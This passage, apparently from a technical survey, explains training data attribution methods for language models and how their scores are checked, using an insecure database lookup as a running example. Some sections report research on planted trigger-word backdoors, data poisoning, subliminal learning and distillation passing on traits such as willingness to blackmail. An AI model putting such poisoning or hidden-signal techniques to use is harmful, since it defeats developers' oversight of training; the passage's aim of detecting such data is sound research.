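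$$(P_i \otimes P_o)\sum_t x_t \otimes \delta_t = \sum_t P_i x_t \otimes P_o \delta_t$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 17 million entries. If $P_i$ and $P_o$ each reduce 4,096 numbers to 64, the projected gradient has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the software never has to build the full one. The two matrices together hold about half a million numbers, while a single matrix projecting the full gradient to the same size would hold 69 billion. LoGra then computes influence in the smaller space, with $M = P^\top(PHP^\top)^{-1}P$.

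Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, using one GPU. EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs of query and training example per second. LoGra scored 79,004, about 6,500 times as many, in a fifth of the memory. At EK-FAC's speed, 256 queries would have taken 11,300 GPU hours. However, LoGra reached its top speed only by handling 256 queries at once. With four at a time, it scored about 1,600 pairs per second, or 130 times EK-FAC's rate. A company asking about one insecure function would be closer to the four-query case. The company would first have to compute and store the projected gradients, which takes about 59 hours for a billion tokens at the fastest reported rate and fills 3.5 terabytes. At the same density, the gradients for the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would fill about 16,000 terabytes.

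Choe and colleagues argue that damping already discards much of the information that the projection removes. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $\sigma$ by $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$, so directions with curvature much smaller than the damping constant $\lambda$ contribute little. This is a good argument for projecting onto the directions with the highest curvature. That version of LoGra beat a random projection on two image tasks but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. For the large language models they used random projections, which the argument doesn't directly cover. On the three models small enough for them to retrain, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

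### Borrowing from the optimizer

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which smooth the gradient over recent steps and divide each component by a running average of its size. A parameter with consistently large gradients therefore moves less than the raw gradient suggests. Two methods account for this when calculating influence scores.

LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, selects fine-tuning data for a target task. It first fine-tunes a LoRA version of the model on a small random sample to get checkpoints and Adam's running averages. For each candidate example, it computes $\Gamma_z$, the step Adam would take on that example, and projects it to a shorter vector. The score is the cosine between this shorter vector and the projected gradient of the target examples, summed over checkpoints. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, planted examples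 made up 90% of LESS's top ten for harmful data but 36% for the silver error. Plain TracIn had 72% for the silver error.

Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar over 160 billion tokens of pretraining data. The method divides each gradient component by the square root of $V$, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, projects the result, and multiplies it by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from projected gradients. It then scales every vector to length 1. The score is the dot product of the query's vector and the example's vector. TrackStar corrects for curvature and removes the effect of gradient length, so it cannot distinguish a large gradient from a small one in the same direction.

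These scores can depend heavily on the wording of the query. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) made five versions of the same target examples, with small changes of wording or format, and used each version to select the top 5% of a fine-tuning dataset. They measured overlap as the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. With LESS on Llama-2-7B, the overlap averaged 48% across five tasks. On Qwen3-4B and a set of school maths problems, it was 13%, so two selections of equal size shared less than a quarter of their examples. TracIn did no better overall. Using the gradient of one well-chosen middle layer instead of all layers raised the average overlap from 48% to 56% for Llama-2-7B and from 40% to 47% for Qwen3-4B. Someone tracing the insecure lookup could run the same check with little effort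 by renaming its variables and seeing whether the top-ranked files change.

If $M$ is symmetric, a small step on the query changes the loss on a training example by the same amount as a small step on the example changes the loss on the query. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid computing a gradient for every training example at query time. The method makes one copy of the model that predicts the query slightly better and another that predicts it slightly worse, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Each query requires two passes over the training data, but these passes compute no gradients, and the method doesn't need to store a vector per example. The score uses the absolute value of the difference, so a file that discourages string-built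 database commands could rank as high as one that encourages them.

### Following the training run

Each later training step multiplies an early update's effect on the parameters by roughly $I - \eta H$, which shrinks the effect quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply. *Unrolling* tracks the effect through every later step. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it requires the parameters from every step, and Bae and colleagues know of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

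Their method, SOURCE, approximates unrolling from a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the accumulated effect of an example in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ is its gradient there times

$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

An influence function without damping uses $1/\sigma$. Suppose $\eta K = 10$. In a direction with curvature 1, both formulas give about 1. With curvature 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5, because training stopped long before the parameters could move that far. A damped influence function with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K) = 0.1$ gives 9.1. The damping constant therefore roughly represents how long the model trained.

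Each later segment then multiplies the effect by another factor, $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, with that segment's own values. This lets SOURCE handle a model that went through pretraining and then fine-tuning. It can estimate how much of a pretraining file's effect survived the second stage, which an ordinary influence function has no way to represent. With one checkpoint per segment the final score is

$$\text{score}(z,q) = g_q^\top \sum_\ell \Big(\prod_{\ell'>\ell} e^{-\eta_{\ell'} K_{\ell'} H_{\ell'}}\Big) F_\ell(H_\ell)\, g_{z,\ell}$$

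SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature and repeats the computation at every checkpoint, so using six checkpoints takes about six times as much compute as an influence function. The largest model Bae and colleagues tested it on was GPT-2, with 120 million parameters.

Methods that follow the training run also have errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured them by removing an example from a single training step, rerunning the rest of training, and comparing the result with the estimate. The largest correctable error came from using formulas for plain gradient descent on models trained with AdamW. The paper's corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, it raised the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.37–0.48 (depending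 on the learning rate) to 0.73–0.84. For Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removed example and the end of training. An insecure file that the model saw early in a long run is therefore harder to score accurately than one it saw near the end. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as following the whole run. They analysed an efficient form of plain unrolling, so the size of the error may differ for SOURCE. SOURCE also has a version for optimizers that rescale the gradient.

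The table summarises the methods. A subscript $c$ marks a quantity taken at a checkpoint, and $\tilde g$ is a gradient after TrackStar's corrections.

| Method | Score | What to store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | $g_q^\top g_z$ | Final model | Large gradients dominate |
| Cosine | $\cos(g_q, g_z)$ | Final model | Loses the size of the effect |
| TracIn | $\sum_c \eta_c\, g_{q,c}^\top g_{z,c}$ | Several checkpoints | Treats every update as permanent |
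| TRAK | $\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z(1-p_z)$ | Several models and their projected gradients | Projection too large for big models |
| LESS | $\sum_c \eta_c \cos(Pg_{q,c}, P\Gamma_{z,c})$ | Checkpoints, Adam's averages, projected steps | Depends on the query's wording |
| LoGra | $(Pg_q)^\top(PHP^\top)^{-1}Pg_z$ | Projected gradients | Disk space |
| TrackStar | $\cos(\tilde g_q, \tilde g_z)$ | Projected gradients, optimizer's averages | Loses the size of the effect |
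| SOURCE | Sum over segments, as above | Checkpoints and curvature for each | Cost grows with each checkpoint |

### Tracing a concept or an activation

All of these methods start from one exact output, or a set of them. The company, however, wants to know about a habit, and the insecure lookup is only one instance of it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with a measure of how strongly the model represents a concept. They find a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the concept, for instance by comparing activations on text that shows a trait with activations on text that doesn't. The strength of the concept on an input is the dot product of $v$ with the activation $a$ at a chosen layer, and Concept Influence uses its gradient in place of $g_q$:

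$$\text{score}(z,v) = \nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: insecure code, bad medical advice, abnormal opinions and faulty maths. They ranked the examples, removed some, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest lowered the evil score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. With insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave a score near 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times higher.

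This is stronger evidence than finding planted examples, because retraining confirmed the effect. But the insecure code experiment measured how hostile the model's answers became, so it doesn't show which examples taught the model to write insecure code. To trace the lookup this way, the company would need a direction for something like "builds commands by joining strings", and would have to check that the model has one.

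Concept Influence takes about as long as an ordinary influence function, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161. Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions by simplifying the formula. They first replace the inverse Hessian and the remaining parameter gradients with identity matrices, which leaves the dot product of $v$ with the loss gradient at the activation. They then approximate that gradient by the difference between the activation on the training answer and the activation on the model's own answer, which cuts the time to 142 seconds. Dropping the activation on the model's own answer as well leaves $v^\top a(z)$, the *vector filter*, which takes 57 seconds.

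The vector filter measures only how strongly an example expresses the concept, whether or not the model has anything left to learn from it. It sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths, which looks nothing like the trait it induces. It did best on OASST1, a real dataset of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest also raised the first score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

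*Representation gradient tracing*, Li and colleagues' method, keeps the exact output but moves the comparison from parameters to activations. For each training example and each query, it joins two vectors from one layer. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that answer. The score is the cosine between the training example's joined vector and the query's.

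In the planted-data tests, when the query was harmful, at least 99% of the new method's top ten examples were harmful too. In a third test, 5% of 5,000 examples contained a trigger word and an altered answer. All of the new method's top ten were these altered examples, while the best other method reached 24% and most were close to the 5% expected by chance. For false facts, the new method's share of correct examples ranged from 90% to nearly 100%. The method took 0.37 hours on Llama-2-7B with LoRA, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 20 for influence functions. With all parameters fine-tuned, it took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 for LESS.

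These impressive numbers measure whether the method can recognise examples of a planted type. Li and colleagues did not retrain without the top-ranked examples to check whether the model's behaviour changed. Half of the joined vector describes the prompt, and harmful requests resemble one another whatever the model learned from them, so a good similarity search might pass the same test. The choice of tokens also seems awkward for code, because the first token of an answer may be `def` whether or not the function is safe, and the flaw in the customer lookup comes several lines later. Li and colleagues also offer a second score that compares gradients token by token within a training example. In the silver experiment it identified the false symbol, and a version for code might point to the line that joins the strings.

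## What can similarity search find, and what does it miss?

Similarity search needs no gradients, and some versions don't need the model at all. The methods differ in what counts as similar: the same words in the same order, the same words in any order, a similar meaning, or a similar state inside the model.

### Exact matching

OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches using an index called a suffix array, which is built in advance because scanning all 4.6 trillion tokens for every response would take far too long. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words. All the places where a phrase occurs are therefore next to each other in the list, and a search that halves the list at each step finds them in about 40 steps.

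Liu and colleagues find the longest match with a single lookup. In a dictionary, the made-up word "carpetry" would fall between "carpeting" and "carpool", and no other entry can share more opening letters with it than the better-matching of these two neighbours. OLMoTrace likewise looks up the output from a given token onwards and compares it with the two neighbouring entries. It repeats this for every token to find all the longest matches.

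Most of these matches are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. For a response of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' test, it keeps 23 matches and retrieves up to ten passages for each. The search took 4.5 seconds per response on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and no GPU.

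A long, unusual match is a good clue to where a model's output came from, but many matches have other explanations. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model solved a competition maths problem, and its line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared verbatim in its fine-tuning data. Anyone who did that calculation correctly could write the same line.

OLMoTrace's rules suit prose better than code. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, so it covers one line of code at most and may end at the dot in `cursor.execute`. If the company searched for the web-shop helper that has forty copies in the training data, each matching line would return ten of the copies at random, without marking the original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renamed variables also break a match into short fragments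 that many files share.

### BM25

BM25, a standard formula in text search, ignores the order of words. It adds up a score for each query word $w$ that occurs in the document $d$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \log\Big(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\Big)\cdot \frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w + k\,\big(1-b+b\,|d|/L\big)}$$

The logarithm gives more weight to rare words. $N$ is the number of documents, and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. If 40 of 80,000 files contain `customers` and 60,000 contain `return`, then `customers` has a weight of 7.6 and `return` has a weight of 0.29.

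The fraction increases with $f_w$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but each further occurrence adds less. The constant $k$ controls how quickly these additions shrink, and is commonly set to 1.5. In a document of average length, one occurrence then counts as 1, two count as 1.43 and ten count as 2.17. The value stays below 2.5 however often the word occurs.

The last part of the formula corrects for length, because a long file is more likely to contain any given word by chance. $|d|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average length, and $b$, often 0.75, sets the strength of the correction. In a file twice as long as the average, a single occurrence counts as 0.69.

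BM25 needs the corpus but not the model. The software indexes which documents contain each word, so it has to score only documents that share a word with the query. BM25 is good at finding support, and it beat Chang and colleagues' gradient method at finding passages that state a fact.

BM25 works less well for the insecure lookup. The word `customers` would dominate the score, while the flaw lies in the quotation marks and plus signs, which many search programs discard. A file that looks up customers safely would outrank a script that joins strings to build file paths. Repeated wording can also mislead BM25. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the nearest neighbours that different methods found in fine-tuning data. BM25's choices often reflected stock instructions that appeared in many prompts.

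### Embeddings and activations

An *encoder* is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Search software compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. This way, it can match an insecure function with a tutorial that describes the same technique in other words. The encoder is separate from the model that wrote the output being traced.

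Representation similarity uses the activations of the model under investigation instead. Schoenegger and Roth take them from the final layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. One reason to prefer this method, given in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), is that the scores reflect how the model itself represents the text, rather than an outside standard. The paper does not claim that the retrieved examples influenced the output.

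Both methods require one pass through a network for each document. The vectors take up little space. At 512 numbers per document and two bytes per number, vectors for the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would fill about 3.3 terabytes, compared with roughly 16,000 terabytes for LoGra's gradients. Long documents would need several vectors each. For representation similarity, computation is a bigger obstacle than storage. Running a whole pretraining corpus through the model, without computing gradients, takes about a third as much computation as pretraining did, though a small encoder needs far less.

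| Method | Needs | Work to prepare the corpus | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Corpus | Sort every position | Provenance |
| BM25 | Corpus | Index every word | Support |
| Separate encoder | Corpus and encoder | Run the encoder on every document | Support in different words |
| Representation similarity | Corpus and model | Run the model on every document | Support, and a rough guide to influence |

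### Why similarity is not influence

A similar example need not have changed the model, and an example that changed it need not look similar. The gradients show how the first can happen. In the notation used for LoGra, a layer's gradient for a single token is $x \otimes \delta$, so the dot product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

$$(x_q \otimes \delta_q)\cdot(x_z \otimes \delta_z) = (x_q^\top x_z)\,(\delta_q^\top \delta_z)$$

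Representation similarity resembles the first factor, but the second depends on the errors the model makes on the two texts, which similarity search doesn't compute. The second factor is close to zero for an example the model already predicts well, and it can be negative when the example continues a similar context with different text. For instance, a file that safely passes the customer's name to the database has the same purpose as the insecure lookup and most of the same words. Similarity search might rank this file near the top, even though training on it made the insecure version less likely.

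*Subliminal learning* is the clearest case of training data influencing behaviour it doesn't resemble. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a teacher model that prefers owls and writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The same process can pass on misaligned behaviour through data that looks harmless. BM25 would find no words shared by the numbers and a sentence about owls, and an encoder would presumably place the numbers near other numbers. The effect occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same base model, so the signal isn't in the meaning of the text.

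### When similarity is good enough

Subliminal learning requires an unusual set-up. Examples that teach a behaviour often display it, and then a search that uses little compute may find them as well as a gradient method that uses much more. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested this by retraining. They studied a fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which sometimes complied with a harmful request if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The model had learned to do this during a stage of training on 378,341 pairs of answers, each teaching it to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one.

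For each training pair, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the model's average activation on the rejected answer from its average activation on the accepted one. For 150 test prompts, they likewise subtracted the activation on a refusal from the activation on a harmful answer, then averaged these differences. They ranked the training pairs by cosine similarity to that average. The subtraction removes much of what two answers to the same prompt have in common, such as their subject. It also puts pairs that teach refusal at the bottom of the ranking instead of alongside pairs that teach compliance.

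They then removed the top-ranked pairs, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave a harmful response. They compared their ranking with one from LESS and one from a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. With no pairs removed, the rate was 7.6%.

| Pairs removed | Activations | LESS | Language model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
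| 30,000 | 2.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 6.7% |

The activation ranking did best of all the methods at the largest removal size, but at the smallest it beat only random removal. Its lowest rate was 2.9% and LESS's was 3.1%, a small difference given that the random removals varied by more than a percentage point, so the two methods seem about equally effective here. The costs differed much more. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model.

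The bad pairs were easy to recognise once found, because in most of the top-ranked ones the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. The experiment supports using similarity as a proxy for influence when the training data shows the behaviour openly.

A direct comparison of rankings is less favourable to similarity search. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned 35 models, from seven base models and five datasets, and applied twelve attribution methods to 1,000 random documents for each model. Gradient and embedding methods produced rankings with almost no correlation. A further test used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy never exceeded 65% between methods from different families, except when word-based methods were paired with embeddings. The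 test is also lenient, because it fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked everything backwards would pass.

Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low-compute filter should come from the same family as the compute-heavy method that follows it. That counts against searching by shared words first and computing influence only for the results, as Grosse and colleagues did for some queries. However, the comparison used 1,000 random documents, most of which have little to do with any particular query, so it may understate agreement about the few that matter. It also doesn't show which method is wrong when two disagree, because Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain without the top-ranked examples.

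### Training an encoder to imitate gradients

In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) try to combine the speed of an encoder with the information in gradients. They train an encoder to place two texts close together when their gradients on a target model point in similar directions, even if the texts differ in meaning.

For their main experiment, they took 3,000 training examples and 1,500 queries and computed each one's LoRA gradient on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They compressed the gradients and calculated the cosine for all 4.5 million pairs. An encoder with 68 million parameters then learned to reproduce those cosines from the text alone, by minimising

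$$\alpha\,(1-r) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the encoder's cosines and the gradient cosines over a batch. The KL term, which measures distance between probability distributions, penalises the encoder for misjudging which examples score highest for each query. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the two terms have equal weight. After training, scoring a new example takes one pass through the encoder and no gradient computation.

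Influcoder processed examples 35 times as fast as LoGra on Qwen3-4B. When LoGra used a smaller model in place of Qwen3-4B, Influcoder was still 18 times as fast and ranked examples more accurately. Influcoder's initial gradients take time to compute, so its total time fell below that of LoGra on the smaller model only after 25,000 examples.

Kachler and colleagues tested accuracy on another model, Pythia-1B. One task was to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 ordinary conversations, where a score of 1 means every toxic example ranks above every ordinary one. On two versions of the task, Influcoder scored 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.66 and 0.76 for LESS. The same encoder without the gradient training scored 0.54 and 0.55, so that training improved accuracy. BM25 and representation similarity scored lower still. On the first version, Influcoder took about six minutes including set-up,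 while LESS took 80. In a second task, tracing altered facts, Influcoder put 46% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 50% for LESS.

Influcoder's main weakness is that it works poorly on data unlike its training data. When the encoder was trained on instructions and answers, its rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the gradient rankings on data of the same kind. On general web text, the correlation fell to 0.06, which makes the scores almost useless. The company would therefore need to train its encoder on gradients from code. Influcoder is also trained to match a cosine that ignores curvature and the size of the effect, so its scores ignore them too.

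### Language models as judges

A developer can also describe the behaviour to a language model and have that model rate how strongly each document shows the behaviour. This requires the documents but not the model that misbehaved. A capable rating model could recognise a command built by joining strings whatever the variables are called, which BM25 can't do. At the price Xiao and Aranguri paid for documents of similar length, rating 80,000 fine-tuning files would cost about $100. Rating 3.2 billion pretraining documents would cost about $4 million, so a company would probably use a cheaper search first.

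Like CodeTracer's verdicts, a judge's ratings measure support rather than influence. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, consider judges effective when documents show the behaviour openly, but expect the task to be much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They focus on *distillation*, which trains a student model on a teacher's responses. Earlier work by Conmy found that a student can acquire a teacher's negative emotion, willingness to blackmail, or political censorship this way. The student can still acquire these traits after developers remove the documents that obviously display them, which are the ones a judge would flag.

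Rosser and colleagues study such hidden signals under controlled conditions using Phantom Transfer, a collection of datasets from poisoned and clean teachers. They report that their new method, GradDiff, can identify the poisoned trait without supervision. A developer who knows the trait can test for it. But if thousands of documents each contribute a little to the trait, there may be no short list of responsible documents to find.

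## How can an attribution score be checked?

An attribution method returns a ranking whether or not the ranking is right, and there is no record of which examples produced an output. Researchers therefore check a method either by retraining the model on altered data to see whether its behaviour changes as the scores predict, or by adding examples whose role they already know to see whether the method finds them.

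### Retraining without one example

The most direct check is to measure the leave-one-out effect. Researchers pick some training examples, retrain without each one, and correlate the measured changes in loss with the scores. A high correlation would show that the method does estimate the leave-one-out effect. Each example takes at least one training run, so these tests tend to be small. Nguyen, Seo and Oh note in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) that Koh and Liang reported results for a single query.

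The measured effect is also noisy. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose that removing one file raises the loss on the insecure lookup by 0.01, and that this loss varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the file and one without has a standard deviation of 0.14, fourteen times the effect. To reduce the standard error to half the effect, the company would need about 800 runs with the file and 800 without.

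Nguyen and colleagues measured how often noise hides the effect of a single training image in small image classifiers. They trained on 150 handwritten digits or 500 small photographs and examined every pairing of a training image with a test image, 385,000 pairs in total. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it. Each group of 50 consisted of five late checkpoints from each of ten runs. A statistical test gave each pair a p-value, which is low when the effect is large relative to the noise. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

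| What varied between runs | Digits, average p-value | Photographs, average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Larger models were noisier. When only the order varied, the average p-value for digits rose from 0.025 with the small network to 0.786 with a vision transformer fine-tuned by LoRA. These figures probably exaggerate the noise somewhat, because a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5 even if no image had any effect.

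A few pairs did have effects that clearly stood out, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs like these, but identifying them takes many training runs. Checking that a method's scores are consistent can't replace those runs. When the starting parameters varied, the cosine similarity of gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 on digits, so its scores were far steadier than the effects it was meant to estimate. In the same experiment, no method's average score correlated with the average measured effect.

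Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic, and describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They compared the effects predicted by unrolling with those measured in retrained models. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but strong for averages over many runs. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Nguyen and colleagues tested influence functions and gradient products rather than unrolling.

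Even if the random choices are fixed, removing one example shifts the later ones into different batches, and a small early difference can grow until training ends at a different minimum. This is one reason Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer to predict the whole spread of retrained models.

### When no single source matters

Averaging over more runs helps only if there is an effect to find, and on large datasets there may be almost none, at least for image generators. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Dai and Gifford introduced a way to remove training data from a generator without retraining it. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), they used it to measure how a generated image changes when one source is removed from the training data.

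Their generator averages the predictions of several diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Each source is used to train a different combination of these models. To remove a source, the software switches off every model trained on it. With four models and two for each source, there are six possible combinations, so the generator can hold six sources. Removing any one source leaves two models, and at least one of them was trained on each of the other five sources. With 20 models and ten for each source, there would be 184,756 combinations.

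Dai and Gifford generated an image, then regenerated it from the same starting noise with each source of training data removed in turn. A source could be a single image, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist. They recorded the largest change that any removal caused, and did this for 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images.

The largest change from removing any one source shrank as the dataset grew, whether the researchers compared pixels or used a model that compares what images depict. Chance alone would make the largest change bigger, because a larger dataset usually has more sources to try. The result also held when they split a set of digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, which kept the share of data removed constant. In a test with purely black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever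 source they removed.

MIT's account of the work, *When AI art has no author*, presents this as the first exact method for large-scale deletion. It is exact only for generators built from separate components, so it can't remove a file from an existing code assistant. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch to check that the unusual design hadn't caused the result. These models showed the same decline between 256 and 1,024 training images.

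They also tested similarity search. They attributed each generated image to the nearest training image, then removed that training image's source and generated the image again. If the new image still had the same nearest neighbour, the attribution must have been wrong, because the model had not been trained on that neighbour. These false attributions became more common as the datasets grew.

Dai and Gifford think the decline occurs because large datasets repeat their important features across many sources. They expect the same decline in other kinds of model because the repetition is in the data, though they tested no language models and their largest dataset was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Public code is also repetitive, and Grosse and colleagues found no single dominant passage, which fits this explanation. But a decline in the average effect doesn't rule out exceptions. Dai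 and Gifford acknowledge earlier evidence that generators trained on around a billion images still produce a near-copy of a training image about once in a million outputs. A code assistant that reproduces an unusual function might be a similar exception.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Attribution methods can still pass tests on large datasets because, as Dai and Gifford point out, most of these tests remove many examples at once. In the earlier example, if 100 files each had an effect of 0.01 and the effects added up, removing them all would raise the loss by 1. That is far more than the noise, so one retrained model would probably be enough to detect it.

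Researchers can remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the resulting model with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. If the behaviour changes more than in the random control, the removed group influenced it, though some members of the group may have contributed nothing. The test doesn't check the order within the group or the scores of the examples left in. Kowal and colleagues used this test for Concept Influence, and Xiao and Aranguri used it for their activation rankings.

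Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the test to show that averaging over runs improves a ranking. They removed 5,000 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, choosing those whose removal was predicted to reduce a classifier's loss on new images the most. Accuracy improved more when they chose images by the average prediction over ten models than when they chose separately for each model.

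Deletion doesn't always work, even with a well-founded ranking. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how fine-tuning teaches a language model to abstain, meaning to decline a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC and 300 example questions, they ranked the fine-tuning data by its influence on abstention. They selected the top 2.5%, which should encourage abstention, and the bottom 2.5%, which should discourage it. Then they retrained four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, after changing the selected examples in one of three ways:

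- deleting them
- doubling their weight in training
- keeping each prompt but rewriting its answer, either to abstain or to do the opposite

The order of the training data stayed the same in every run, and random selections served as controls.

Deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. But rewriting the same examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and moved it more than rewriting random examples did.

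Luo and colleagues got much the same result when they repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher scores are better. The score was 0.841 with the data unchanged.

| Change to the selected examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
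| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the bottom-ranked examples should have made the model less safe, but it gave the highest safety score in the table. Only rewriting answers to comply with harmful requests made a large difference, and safety fell most when the rewritten examples were top-ranked. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting top-ranked examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, only slightly further than rewriting random ones, which lowered it to 0.346. Rewriting the top-ranked answers to refuse also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

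Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of deleting or upweighting examples, so they failed the test on these tasks. Rewriting tests whether new answers have more effect in the selected examples than elsewhere. It replaces the original answers with opposing ones, so a large effect doesn't prove that the original examples taught the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri did get results from deletion, perhaps because their top-ranked pairs explicitly taught the fault and the remaining data didn't make up for their loss.

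Rewriting the top-ranked files so that they pass the customer's name safely may work better for the company than deleting them. The insecure lookup suits this approach because it has a clear safe alternative. However, Luo and colleagues tested rewriting only on abstention and refusal, not on code.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the top-ranked examples tests only the top of a ranking. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) uses the scores of the whole dataset. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), a paper on image generators, explains that LDS treats attribution as a prediction problem, in which a good method should predict what a model trained on any given subset of the training data would output.

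To compute an LDS, researchers draw $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$, often containing half of the data each, and train a model on every one. They record each model's output $f$ on the query, for instance the log-probability of the insecure function. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the measured outputs:

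$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big(\Big[\sum_{z \in S_i}\text{score}(z,q)\Big]_{i=1}^{M},\; \big[f(q;\theta_{S_i})\big]_{i=1}^{M}\Big)$$

Suppose a method scores four training files, giving A a 5, B a 3, C a 2 and D a 1. The company trains models on four of the possible pairs of files.

| Files used | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 3 | 1 | −9.1 | 1 |
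| B and D | 4 | 2 | −8.2 | 3 |
| B and C | 5 | 3 | −8.6 | 2 |
| A and B | 8 | 4 | −7.0 | 4 |

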